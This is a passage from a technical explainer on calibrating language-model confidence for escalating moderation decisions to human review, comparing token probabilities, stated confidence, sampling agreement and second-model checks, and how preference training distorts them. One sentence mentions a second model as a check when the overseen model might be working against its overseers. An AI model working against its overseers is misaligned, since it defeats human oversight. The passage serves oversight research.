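Post-training led to 10 to 35 times as many errors at a confidence of 0.95 or above. The table shows how many answers at that confidence were wrong.

| Model | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 of 2,475 (3.9%) | 1,366 of 5,499 (24.8%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 of 1,935 (2.6%) | 1,768 of 6,908 (25.6%) |
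| Llama-3.1-8B | 38 of 1,444 (2.6%) | 596 of 5,592 (10.7%) |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 of 1,746 (3.2%) | 560 of 5,326 (10.5%) |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 of 2,831 (3.7%) | 2,061 of 8,788 (23.5%) |

Under Chow's rule, a threshold of 0.95 is right when an error is 20 times as bad as a review. If the model is calibrated, at most 5% of the answers it keeps will be wrong. The base version of Mistral-7B meets that standard. In the tuned version, about a quarter of the kept answers are wrong, so keeping an answer is on average about five times as bad as reviewing it.

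The rise in confident errors from 97 to 1,366 somewhat overstates the problem, because the tuned model also gives more than twice as many answers with a probability above 0.95. The error rate among those answers rises about sixfold. The fall in accuracy from 52.3% to 41.6% explains little of this, because it added only about a fifth to the total number of errors. Faulty marking explains even less, since two annotators checked 500 of the confident errors by hand and confirmed that 493 were wrong.

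The 0.95 threshold still catches about nine in ten of the tuned Mistral's wrong answers. But three quarters of all its answers also fall below the threshold, so people would be answering most of the questions themselves.

Raising the threshold further helps only a little. When Huang and colleagues dropped the least confident 30% of the tuned Mistral's answers with confidence above 0.95, accuracy rose from 74.6% to 79.1%. The errors are also stable. The researchers sampled ten more replies, with some randomness, to the questions that the tuned models had confidently got wrong, and 68.4% of the errors recurred with the same wrong name.

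### Template or weights?

Some of this could come from the prompt. A tuned model normally receives a question inside a chat template, a fixed wrapper that marks where the user's message ends and the reply begins. Huang and colleagues therefore also gave three tuned models a bare prompt, with just "Q:" before the question and "A:" after it. The table shows the number of confident errors. (Mistral's base count is 63 here, against 97 in the main results.)

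| Model | Base model | Tuned, chat template | Tuned, bare prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| Llama-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

The researchers conclude that changes in the models' weights account for most of the increase. The weights clearly matter, since the tuned models make 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models even without the template. But "most" is hard to reconcile with the table, because the share of the increase that remains with the bare prompt is 51% for Mistral, 34% for Qwen and only 15% for Llama.

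The comparison is also confounded. The bare prompt left out the instruction and two worked examples in the base models' prompt, and omitting them could have lowered the tuned models' confidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) provides better support for the role of the weights. When researchers asked models how confident they were, tuned models were worse calibrated than base models regardless of the chat template.

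### From names to option letters

Huang and colleagues measured free-text answers rather than option letters. Averaging over several tokens can hide uncertainty about the first one, whereas an option letter has no later tokens to raise its score. Once a model has produced the start of a name, the rest is often nearly certain. If the first token of a three-token name has a probability of 0.86 and the other two have 1.00, the average is 0.95.

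This explains only part of the result, because the first tokens' probabilities were nearly as extreme. In 500 confident errors from the tuned Mistral, the first token had an average probability of 0.948. Ranking the confident answers by first-token probability also didn't separate right from wrong any better than ranking them by the probability of the whole answer.

A more important difference is that a lettered question usually displays the right answer. A model that can't recall who directed an obscure film has to come up with a name if the question is open-ended, but it might recognise the right one in a list. Moderation also depends less on obscure facts, so the tenfold to 35-fold increase probably doesn't apply to flagging decisions.

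More direct evidence comes from option-token probabilities. Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, read the rescaled probabilities of two post-trained open models on 37 datasets. On the 22 datasets with a choice among listed options, Gemma-4-E4B had an average confidence of 0.936 and an accuracy of 72.8%. On ANLI, a set of inference questions designed to be hard for language models, only 63.2% of the more confident half of its answers were right. A company that escalated the less confident half would still accept wrong answers in more than a third of the remaining cases.

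The larger Qwen3.8-27B did far better on the same requests. The more confident half of its answers was 88.0% correct on ANLI and 97.6% correct on MMLU. The objection to option-letter probabilities therefore applies much more to some models than to others, and post-training alone does not determine which. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) compared base and tuned models and likewise found that confidence was higher after tuning but calibration did not change uniformly.

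A model's errors can become more confident even as its confidence gets better at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) found that instruction tuning made DeepSeek-Coder more certain about programs that failed their tests, although its certainty also separated passing from failing programs better than before.

### When every option is wrong

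Rescaling can produce confident errors of its own. The rescaled probabilities of the listed options must sum to 1, even if none of the options is right. Suppose a prompt offers "(A) spam", "(B) harassment" and "(C) nudity", and the post is a fake investment offer that the policy does not cover. If the logits are 4, 1 and 1, spam gets a confidence of 0.91.

Letter mass probably gives little warning of this, because tuned models nearly always reply with a letter when told to. In tests by Deußer and colleagues, letter mass was at least 0.93 on 99% of the questions.

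Munot (2026), in *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, measured the problem in Jev, Liquid d1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions, three commercial "decision models" that write no text and return a probability for each listed choice. In one task, which resembles moderation, the models were given the facts of a human rights case and had to choose which of ten articles of the European Convention on Human Rights were violated. In 153 cases the correct answer was none of them, but the models still gave their top article an average probability of 0.83 to 0.87.

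On cases with exactly one violated article, the same models had calibration errors of only 1 to 3 percentage points. A company that checked calibration only on cases with a right option would have missed the problem.

Adding a "none of the above" option is the obvious fix, though the base models of 2022 chose it too rarely. In Munot's tests, the models picked it at least 93% of the time when the other choices were plainly irrelevant, but only 7% to 37% of the time on the human rights cases. It seems to fail where a moderation team would need it most, on cases that look like violations but are not. GPT-6 Luna Decisions could also refuse to answer, and did so for nearly half of the lists of randomly chosen options but few of the other lists.

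General-purpose models that write out their reasoning do better but still make this mistake. In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) removed the right answer from 1,118 ten-option mathematics questions. They told models to abstain if no option was valid and set a one-point penalty for a wrong choice. Nine models nevertheless chose a wrong option in 9.9% to 52.2% of cases, with GPT-5 at 11.6% and Claude Sonnet 5 at 20.7%.

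Ignorance was not the main cause of these errors. On questions that a model had always answered correctly with the right option present, GPT-5 chose a wrong option 10.2% of the time without that option, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 19.4% of the time. Changing the penalty from half a point to two points made little difference. Mentioning that there might be no valid option helped much more, cutting Gemini 3.0 Flash's error rate on such questions from about 31% to 9%. The study recorded choices but not probabilities, so it does not show how many of these errors a threshold would have caught.

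Even a yes-or-no question can leave out an option. Porcedda (2026), in *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it*, compared Jev's answers in different formats on questions with known probabilities. The pattern fitted a hidden third option, "uncertain", that disappears when Jev has to choose between true and false. In Porcedda's example the shares are 0.400 for true, 0.233 for false and 0.367 for uncertain. Dropping the last and rescaling gives

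$$\frac{0.400}{0.400 + 0.233} \approx 0.632.$$

If an error carries a loss of 100 and a review a loss of 45, acting on "true" at 0.632 has an expected loss of 36.8, so the software does not escalate. If the uncertain share could turn out to be false, the expected loss could be as high as 60, and the software would escalate under a cautious rule. The example shows how rescaling can make a reason for review look like confidence, though it is weaker evidence than the court cases because the uncertain share is inferred from a fitted curve.

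The sum-to-1 rule can also cause the opposite mistake. If a post breaks two rules, the two right answers must split the probability, so a clear violation may look doubtful. Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each rule avoids this, although in Munot's tests the probabilities from such questions were poorly calibrated in the middle of the scale.

### Strict error targets

Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, set thresholds much as a hospital or a moderation team might. They chose a target error rate, used questions with known answers to find the threshold that kept the most answers without exceeding that rate, and then measured the error rate on new questions. They tested four tuned models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on trivia and medical questions with short free-text answers.

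Their signals were based on entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability. One was the average log probability of the answer's tokens, which ranks answers in the same order as the confidence Huang and colleagues used. Another, semantic entropy, measures how much the meanings of several sampled answers vary.

For Ministral 8B on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, no entropy signal could bring the error rate down to 15% while still letting the model answer a useful share of the questions. When the researchers set the threshold for a stricter target, the actual error rate stayed well above that target. The invented example of 1,000 answers has the same kind of floor on its error rate.

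For Qwen3 4B on TriviaQA, semantic entropy had a fairly good AUROC of 0.844. But many answers, both right and wrong, had an entropy of zero, so no threshold could separate the right ones from the wrong ones.

A partial fix was to train a small classifier on the model's internal activations to predict whether its answer would be right. The classifier gave different scores to answers that all had zero entropy, and often rated the wrong ones as riskier. Combining it with entropy lowered the error floor on BioASQ and improved most of the other results. But the classifier needs labelled answers for training, and on the hardest medical questions it did not reliably help semantic entropy meet its targets. Phillips and colleagues also caution that larger models may fail in different ways.

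### Asking a second model

All of these signals, including the classifier's, come from the model that people are trying to oversee, so relying on them means assuming that it is not working against its overseers. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) instead has a second model read the first one's answer and measures how improbable that answer is under the second model.

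Checking an answer with a second model is simple when the answer is a letter. The software gives the second model the same question and looks up its option-token probability for the letter that the first model chose. If the first model chose A with a probability of 0.97 and the second gives A 0.05, the case goes to a human.

Across 15 pairs of models on MMLU, this signal had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own entropy. In the most striking pair, OLMo-7B's own entropy was almost no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.503, and having Qwen2.5-7B read its answers raised this to 0.896. The second model in these pairs did not have to be much more accurate than the first, but it was never less accurate. The largest models in the study had about 8 billion parameters. A second model may add less to a model like GPT-4o, whose own probabilities already rank its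 answers well.

An even simpler check for lettered answers is whether both models choose the same letter. In the MMLU pairs where the second model was clearly more accurate, this worked about as well, with an average AUROC of 0.756 against 0.749. It also works with models whose interfaces return no probabilities.

A second model can catch only the mistakes it does not share. Qwen2.5-7B's signal on Mistral-7B's answers to TriviaQA questions had an AUROC of 0.42, worse than chance, while Mistral's own entropy reached 0.847. Models trained on much the same text may well make the same mistakes, and if both assign high probability to the same wrong answer, neither signal will send it to a human.

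## The case for asking the model or sampling it instead

A company can estimate a model's confidence without token probabilities by asking the model how sure it is, or by putting the same question to it several times and counting how often the answers agree. People who favour these methods point out that they are the only option for some models. In *I-CALM* (2026), Zong, Li and colleagues compared ways of getting models to withhold doubtful answers. They could use token probabilities from Meta's Llama 3 8B, but not from GPT-5 mini or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite through those models' interfaces.

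They also argue that training on human preferences may distort a model's token probabilities more than its stated confidence. When the answer is a sentence, its tokens can be probable because the wording is natural, even if the claim is false. That last argument barely applies to an option letter, which has no wording to vary.

### Asking for a number

Verbalized confidence is confidence that the model states in words or numbers. The simplest prompt asks for it along with the answer. Bentegeac and colleagues told chatbots to give the letter of the correct answer and then a confidence level from 0 to 100, in a fixed template of two short sentences. This adds a few tokens but requires no extra call to the model.

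Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, compared this plain request with four others. In the first, the model reasoned step by step before giving its answer and confidence. In the second, it gave a confidence for each step and the software multiplied them, so five steps at 0.95 would give 0.77. In the third, it listed its few best guesses with a probability for each, which pushed it to consider alternatives. The fourth took a second call, in which the software showed the model the question and a possible answer in a new conversation and asked how likely that answer was to be correct. None of the five methods was best in every test.

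The prompt can also ask the model to express its confidence in words. One scale has ten classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a tenth of the probability range, and the software converts the model's choice to the midpoint of its interval.

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known evidence for asking the model. It tested models trained with RLHF, including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude, on questions with short factual answers. The models' verbalized confidence was usually better calibrated than their answer probabilities, often with about half the calibration error.

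The result is weaker evidence against option-token probabilities than it may seem. Tian and colleagues estimated the answer probabilities from ten sampled replies instead of reading them from the tokens, so in effect they compared verbalized confidence with sampling agreement, on free-text answers. In some of their tests, such as GPT-4 on trivia, verbalized confidence also had the lower calibration error but was no better at identifying which answers to keep.

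A month later, Xiong and colleagues reported less encouraging results. Across five models and eight sets of questions, the models mostly stated confidence levels between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. GPT-4 did best, but its average AUROC was only 0.627, while GPT-3's was 0.513. Better prompts reduced calibration error more than they improved AUROC. Telling GPT-3.5 that it was "cautious" instead of "confident" made little difference.

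In their oddest case, GPT-4 with written reasoning got 93.6% right on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and gave every answer a confidence of 100%. The calibration error therefore equalled the error rate, 0.064, which looks excellent even though a reviewer could not have used the confidence scores to choose which answers to check.

In newer models, verbalized confidence can be more useful than that. In tests by Zong and colleagues, GPT-5 mini got 53% of PopQA's questions about obscure facts wrong. Keeping only the 56% of answers with the highest verbalized confidence lowered the error rate to 32%. This withheld 66% of the wrong answers but only 18% of the right ones.

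Zong and colleagues also let the model decide whether to answer. Their prompt asked for a confidence, listed some principles of honesty, and announced a score of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". By the logic of Chow's rule, answering gives a higher expected score than "I don't know" only when the chance of being right is above 0.7. For GPT-5 mini, a software threshold on verbalized confidence worked slightly better than this prompt, but for the other two models the prompt worked better. Simply telling the model to admit when it was unsure risked too many abstentions, and Llama 3 8B then answered only 0.2% of the questions.

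### Counting repeated answers

Sampling agreement is the share of repeated replies that give the same answer. If $\tilde{Y}$ is the answer under examination and $Y_1,\dots,Y_M$ are the sampled answers, then

$$C = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\{Y_i = \tilde{Y}\},$$

where the bold 1 equals 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they do not. Five replies of A, A, B, A and A give A a confidence of 0.8.

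Replies to the same question can differ only if the software draws tokens at random according to their probabilities. The software can also vary the question by paraphrasing it or adding a misleading hint, such as "I think the answer might be B", on the theory that a well-founded answer should stay the same despite a bad hint. In tests on GPT-3.5, Xiong and colleagues found that repeating the question unchanged had the best average AUROC, 0.730, against about 0.69 for paraphrases and 0.70 for misleading hints.

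Entropy uses the whole spread of answers, not just the share of one. If $p_a$ is the share of replies that give answer $a$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_a p_a \ln p_a.$$

*When Models Hesitate* (Arana, Carandang and colleagues, 2026) calls this measure answer instability and computes it from five replies. It is 0 when all five agree, 0.50 for a 4–1 split, 0.67 for 3–2 and 0.95 for 3–1–1, so it can take only three values on a two-option question. A team that can review a tenth of its posts may find that a third of them are tied at the score where its review capacity runs out, and it then has to choose among those arbitrarily.

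Unlike option letters, free-text answers have to be grouped by meaning before they can be counted. A common method puts two answers in the same group if a smaller language model classifies each as implying the other. The entropy over these groups, called semantic entropy, is one of the signals that failed to meet strict error targets in the tests by Phillips and colleagues.

| Signal | Extra model calls per question | Needs token probabilities? |
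|---|---|---|
| Option-token probability | none | yes |
| Verbalized confidence, same reply | none | no |
| Verbalized confidence, separate request | 1 | no |
| Agreement among M replies | M − 1 | no |
| Agreement grouped by meaning | M − 1, plus comparisons by a smaller model | no |

### What the extra samples buy

For a model that replies with only a letter, sampling is mostly a slow way to measure the option-token probability, which anyone with access to it can read exactly from a single call. If A has a probability of 0.9 and the software samples without changing the temperature, the share of replies that agree on A approaches 0.9 as the number of replies grows. A few replies give only a rough estimate. Five replies will all be A 59% of the time in this case, but also 17% of the time when A's probability is only 0.7.

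Written reasoning changes this, because each reply can reason differently. The overall probability of answer $a$ is an average over the possible chains of reasoning $r$:

$$P(a) = \sum_r P(r)\,P(a \mid r).$$

The probability of the answer letter at the end of a reply is $P(a \mid r)$, which is conditional on that reply's chain of reasoning. Suppose six of ten replies end in A and four in B, each with a letter probability of 0.99. Reading a single reply gives a confidence of 0.99, whereas counting all ten gives A 0.6.

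Sampling already produced large gains on arithmetic in 2023. When Xiong and colleagues had GPT-3.5 reason in writing about school maths problems, its verbalized confidence had an AUROC of 0.548. Using agreement among five replies raised this to 0.927. The improvement on law exam questions was smaller, from 0.522 to 0.656.

Arana and colleagues found similar results on multiple choice with the newer models GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The entropy of five replies had an AUROC of 0.656 on multiple-choice questions, 0.680 on school maths, and 0.963 on instructions that a program could check, such as writing a list in a given format. The samples were small, with 50 multiple-choice questions per model. For GPT-4o, which made few mistakes, the 95% interval for the AUROC over all tasks ran from 0.51 to 0.77.

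### Direct comparisons on lettered questions

Bentegeac and colleagues took verbalized confidence and option-token probability from the same replies, so differences in the answers cannot explain any gap between the two signals. Nine models answered 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam. Verbalized confidence had an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.68, compared with 0.71 to 0.87 for option-token probability. Median verbalized confidence was at least 90 for every model and 100 for GPT-3.5.

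Based on the study's figures, the best threshold on GPT-4o's option-token probability would send about 28% of the questions to a human, including 87% of the model's mistakes. The best threshold on its verbalized confidence would send about 38%, including only 74% of the mistakes. Both thresholds were chosen on the same questions used to test them, so they would probably do a little worse in real use. The best probability threshold rounds to 100%, so the software must keep several decimal places.

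Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, investigated what verbalized confidence measures if it tracks correctness so loosely. In the first of two stages, a model chose an option without reasoning. It then saw the question and its answer in a separate request and estimated how likely the answer was to be correct. In the second stage, the model saw its answer again and decided whether to give it to a user or abstain. The first-stage prompts did not mention this decision.

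Kumaran tested Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B on factual questions with four options and harder science questions with ten. The option-token probabilities were temperature-scaled, with the temperature fitted on other questions. Across the eight combinations of model and question set, these probabilities predicted correctness with an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.80. The AUROC was 0.53 to 0.65 for confidence the models stated in words and 0.51 to 0.68 for confidence they stated in numbers. On the ten-option questions, Gemma 4 gave a confidence of 100 more than 98% of the time.

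Verbalized confidence predicted whether the model would later stand by its answer much better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. When the model chose from the ten verbal classes, the AUROC was typically 0.13 higher for predicting the decision than for predicting correctness. For option-token probabilities, the typical difference was 0.02.

### The residual analysis

That difference alone does not show that verbalized confidence measures anything besides correctness. A model might form a rough estimate of whether it is right and abstain when that estimate is low. The estimate would then predict very well whether the model abstains, even if it reflected only evidence about correctness.

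Kumaran therefore removed the part of verbalized confidence that option-token probabilities can account for. The method fits a straight line,

$$\text{verbalized confidence} = \alpha + \beta \times \text{option-token probability} + \varepsilon,$$

and keeps the residual $\varepsilon$. If the line predicts 0.80 for some answer and the model states 0.95, the residual is 0.15. The same can be done in reverse, leaving the part of the option-token probability that verbalized confidence cannot account for. The table gives the median AUROC of each residual.

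| What remains of | Predicting correctness | Predicting the later decision |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Option-token probability | 0.69 | 0.63 |

After removing the overlap between verbalized confidence and option-token probability, verbalized confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, but it still helps predict whether the model will commit to an answer. Option-token probability keeps most of its predictive value for both correctness and commitment. The pattern persisted when Kumaran removed the warnings to be careful from the second-stage prompt.

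Kumaran interprets the leftover part as a readiness to commit that is separate from evidence about the answer. The analysis can't fully establish this, because the leftover part would look the same if the model misjudged an answer when rating it and repeated the misjudgement when deciding. Gemma 4's internal activations do show that the later decision was largely settled early. Right after the model answered, before it was asked about abstaining, a simple classifier could predict the decision from these activations with an AUROC of 0.94, but could predict correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66.

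Both interpretations have the same implication for escalation. Verbalized confidence added almost no information about correctness beyond the option-token probability, at least when models answered without reasoning.

With written reasoning, the option-token probability no longer had an advantage over verbalized confidence. Kumaran could compare the two signals in seven combinations of reasoning model and question set, and verbalized confidence ranked answers better in four. It still predicted the model's decisions better than it predicted correctness.

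### Confidence in one's own answer

A model's verbalized confidence also depends on who appears to have given the answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* tested six tuned models on MMLU questions. The researchers put an answer either in the model's own earlier reply or in the user's message, then asked the model how confident it was in that answer. They did this with all four options for each question, so three quarters of the answers were wrong.

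Models were more confident in the same answer when it appeared to be their own. The average increase was 16 percentage points for P(True), 18 for stated percentages and 27 for a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high". The increase varied widely between models. For stated percentages, it was 35 points in Qwen3 30B but under 2 in Llama 3.1 70B. Calibration error also rose, by an average of 0.10, 0.18 and 0.26 for the three methods respectively.

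The remedy is to present the model's answer as if the user had suggested it. This takes a separate request but no retraining, and anyone who relies on verbalized confidence should probably do it. It might not help much in choosing which cases to escalate. If the stated confidence drops by 18 points for every answer, the numbers become more realistic but the answers keep the same ranking.

The bias may have made verbalized confidence look worse in the direct comparisons, since Bentegeac and colleagues asked for a confidence score right after the model gave its answer, and Kumaran told the model in the prompts that the answer was its own. But raising every score by the same amount would not lower the AUROC, so the bias can explain the poor rankings only if it raised scores more for wrong answers than for right ones, or pushed many scores to the same maximum.

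### Learning from pairs of replies

Sampling agreement works best with models that reason in writing, but these models also take the most compute to sample. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) looked for a way to do the sampling once, in advance, instead of on every question, in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*.

They collect two replies to each of a few hundred practice questions and record whether the answers agree. One pair reveals little about its own question, but many pairs together are informative. Suppose the token probability is about 0.95 on 50 of the questions, and the two replies agree on 35 of them. The average agreement at that level is then about 0.70, so the software learns to turn 0.95 into 0.70. In symbols, if $B$ is 1 when a pair agrees and 0 when it doesn't, $S$ is the true rate of agreement for the question and answer, and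 $U$ is the original score, then

$$E[B \mid U] = E[S \mid U].$$

The software fits a step function that never falls as $U$ rises. After that, each new question needs only one reply. No one has to supply correct answers at any point, including during the fitting.

The researchers tested nine reasoning models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on maths, science and trivia. The models answered in free text, so the token probabilities are not those of option letters. The table shows averages over 36 combinations of model and question set.

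| Signal | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability, whole reply | 0.197 | 0.655 |
| Token probability, final answer only | 0.296 | 0.622 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.268 | 0.635 |
| Token probability, corrected with pairs | 0.069 | 0.647 |
| Classifier trained on agreement | 0.084 | 0.708 |
| Agreement among 100 replies | 0.090 | 0.836 |

Correcting the token probability with pairs removed most of its calibration error but did not improve its ranking of answers. To improve that, Zollo and colleagues trained a classifier to predict agreement from the model's internal state, using five replies to each training question. The classifier ranked answers best among the signals that need only one reply and no correct answers, though it recovered less than a third of the advantage of drawing 100 replies. It worked about as well with another model's representation of the text,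 so customers of closed models can use it too.

This all depends on agreement indicating correctness, but a model can repeat the same mistake. The near-certain errors that Huang and colleagues found recurred in about two thirds of new samples. Agreement among 100 replies had a calibration error of 0.037 on maths but 0.144 on science and trivia. This fits the idea that faulty reasoning goes wrong in different ways each time, while a false belief tends to produce the same wrong answer.

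### Lower calibration error, worse ranking

Tian and colleagues found verbalized confidence better calibrated than answer probabilities, and later researchers found it worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Both findings can be true because a signal can be better calibrated yet worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. In the table above, for example, the corrected token probability has a lower calibration error than agreement among 100 replies but a far lower AUROC.

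Suppose a model labels 100 posts and gets 80 right. When asked, it always states a confidence of 80%, so its stated confidence has a calibration error of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5. Its option-token probability is 0.99 on 75 posts, of which 5 are mislabeled, and 0.90 on the other 25, of which 15 are mislabeled. That probability has a calibration error of 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.81.

With the earlier costs of 10 for an error and 3 for a review, the threshold is 0.7. Neither signal falls below it, so the software escalates nothing and the 20 errors cost 200. If the company checks some labelled posts and learns that answers with a probability of 0.90 are right only 40% of the time, it can raise the threshold to 0.95 and send those 25 posts to a human. This catches 15 errors and lowers the total cost to 125. Checking would not make the constant 80% useful, because it is the same for every post.

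A company that can label a few dozen or a few hundred cases should choose its signal mainly by how well it ranks correct answers above wrong ones, because rescaling with those labels can fix poor calibration but not a poor ranking. Calibration matters more when there are no labels and the company has to set the threshold directly from the costs. Verbalized confidence is a doubtful choice there too, because Xiong and colleagues found it to be overconfident.

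### Choosing a signal, or combining two

If a model answers with a letter and no written reasoning, and its interface returns probabilities, the option-token probability is the best of the three signals. It costs nothing extra and ranked answers better in both direct comparisons. If the interface hides the probabilities, repeated sampling can estimate them, and ten or twenty one-letter replies cost little compared with a human review.

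Sampling agreement is the best-supported confidence signal for models that reason before they answer, though most of the evidence comes from maths and short factual questions. Whether the extra samples are worth the money depends on how serious an error would be. Verbalized confidence makes most sense when token probabilities are unavailable and there is no budget for sampling, as with GPT-5 mini on trivia. A team that uses verbalized confidence should check how many cases share the top value before promising to review a particular fraction of cases.

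Combining stated confidence with sampling has had mixed results. Xiong and colleagues weighted each sampled answer by the confidence stated with it. Replies of A at 0.9, A at 0.8 and B at 0.6 give A a score of 1.7 / 2.3, or 0.74, instead of the 0.67 it would get if each answer counted equally. On GPT-4, weighting improved the AUROC on five of six question sets, with the largest gain on business ethics, from 0.56 to 0.84. But on school maths the AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.41, worse than chance, and the average over all six sets was 0.669 with or without the weights.

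Kumaran's data give little reason to add verbalized confidence to option-token probabilities. When both were used to predict correctness, verbalized confidence alone typically contributed about 2% of what the two signals explained together, while option-token probabilities alone contributed 42% to 87%. These figures are for models that answered directly. When written reasoning has pushed the probability of the chosen letter close to 1, a second signal could help more, and a team with labelled cases can test whether it does.

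## What preference training and format training do to the probabilities

Most chat models that a company could use as a moderator have gone through preference training. The best-known evidence of how this affects option-token probabilities is a pair of plots in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). For part of the MMLU exam questions, OpenAI grouped the options A, B, C and D by the probability the model gave them and checked how often the options in each group were right. In the base model, probability and accuracy agreed closely. After post-training, which included RLHF, they agreed much less, even though the two versions did equally well on multiple-choice exams on average.

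Calibration plots don't show whether training changed which answers have the lowest confidence, which matters most for a review queue. Training may only stretch the confidence scale, so that 0.75 becomes 0.9 and 0.9 becomes 0.99. With two options, a single temperature could then correct the probabilities, and the same posts would still rank lowest. But training may also change the ranking, and no temperature can repair that.

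### How training changes the odds

Preference training starts from a reference model, usually a base model that has already learned from example replies. In RLHF, people compare pairs of replies, and a separate reward model learns from these comparisons to give every reply $y$ a score, $r(y)$. Training then searches for the probabilities $\pi$ that maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

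The KL term, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities have moved from those of the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving. The solution is

$$\pi(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. DPO skips the reward model and learns from the comparisons directly, but it aims at the same solution. For two options, $Z$ cancels:

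$$\ln\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} + \frac{r(A)-r(B)}{\beta}.$$

The left side is the log-odds of A against B, which on a lettered question is the difference between the two logits. Training adds the reward gap divided by $\beta$.

Suppose the reference model gives A 60% and B 40%, the reward gap is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.5. The log-odds of A rise by 2, which multiplies the odds by $e^2$, or about 7.4. The odds go from 1.5 to 1 to about 11 to 1, so the probability of A rises from 60% to 92%. If the raters liked A for its tone, the evidence that A is correct is no stronger than before.

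This derivation covers a simple case in which training reaches the optimum and the reward applies to the options themselves. Real preference data mostly compares whole replies in conversations, so any effect on option letters is a side effect. Nobody knows the reward gaps in advance, either.

The same arithmetic explains what Xiao, Hou and colleagues call preference collapse (*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, 2025), in which the trained model gives the favoured reply a larger share of the probability than the share of people who preferred it. If the reference model is split 50/50 between replies A and B, and 70% of raters prefer A, the standard reward model gives A a reward that is $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or 0.85, higher than B's. With $\beta = 0.1$, training raises the log-odds of A by 8.5, which brings its probability above 99.9%. Xiao and colleagues argue that this concentration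 of probability on one reply carries over to multiple-choice questions, whether or not the chosen option is right.

### When one temperature is enough

A temperature divides the log-odds by $T$. If the old log-odds were $z$ and training added a shift $s$, the temperature restores the old value only if

$$\frac{z+s}{T} = z, \quad\text{that is, if } s = (T-1)\,z.$$

So the shift must be proportional to the old log-odds, with the same factor for every question.

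Preference training would multiply all log-odds by the same factor if raters always preferred the right answer and the base model was calibrated. Among questions where the base model gives A 60%, A is right 60% of the time, so raters prefer it 60% of the time. A reward model that has no more information about the questions than the base model will then learn a gap of $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, which is the base model's log-odds, $z$. Training adds $z/\beta$ to the log-odds. With $\beta = 0.5$, all log-odds triple, and a temperature of 3 restores the original probabilities. An early Anthropic experiment fits this pattern, in which Kadavath and colleagues largely corrected an RLHF model's calibration with $T = 2.5$.

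Suppose instead that training adds 2 to the log-odds of whichever answer was already ahead. An answer at 0.60 moves to 0.92, and one at 0.90 moves to 0.985. A temperature of 5.9 brings the first back to 0.60 but lowers the second to 0.67, so no single temperature corrects both. The ranking is unchanged, so a more flexible correction could still restore the original probabilities, and a team that reviews the least confident tenth of its posts would review the same posts as before.

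Training can also reward one option regardless of the evidence. If raters prefer caution, it might add 2 to the log-odds of "flag" on every post:

| Post | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Borderline | do not flag, 0.60 | flag, 0.83 |
| Clearly harmless | do not flag, 0.90 | do not flag, 0.55 |

The harmless post now goes to a human, and the model confidently flags the borderline post. Subtracting 2 from the logit of "flag" would fix this, but dividing by a temperature cannot. A changed ranking may still be better than the old one if the reward favours the right option on questions where the base model was unsure.

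### Format training and choice training

He and colleagues used their distinction between answer uncertainty (which option is right) and format uncertainty (whether the reply starts with a letter) to find which part of training causes the overconfidence. They compared Llama base models of 7 to 70 billion parameters with two families of chat models built on them, Vicuna and Llama-2-Chat. The seven tasks included answering exam questions, solving logic puzzles, classifying film reviews and detecting toxic comments.

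Averaged over the tasks, every chat model had a higher calibration error than its base model. In larger models the accuracy gap shrank or reversed, but the calibration gap did not close. With five worked examples in the prompt, the base models answered with a letter and their probabilities were well calibrated. The same examples changed the format of the chat models' replies but hardly changed their overconfidence. This suggests that the problem was in the chat models' uncertainty about the answers, which a better prompt could not restore.

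He and colleagues also tracked confidence in two 7-billion-parameter models during training. In the one built on Llama, confidence rose during both supervised training on example replies and reinforcement learning. In Zephyr, built on Mistral, confidence stayed flat during supervised training, then rose sharply during DPO.

Real training changes format and answers together, so the researchers designed six small training schemes to separate the two effects. The trivial task was to pick the one option out of four that matches a word in the question.

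| What the training targets | Supervised version | DPO version |
|---|---|---|
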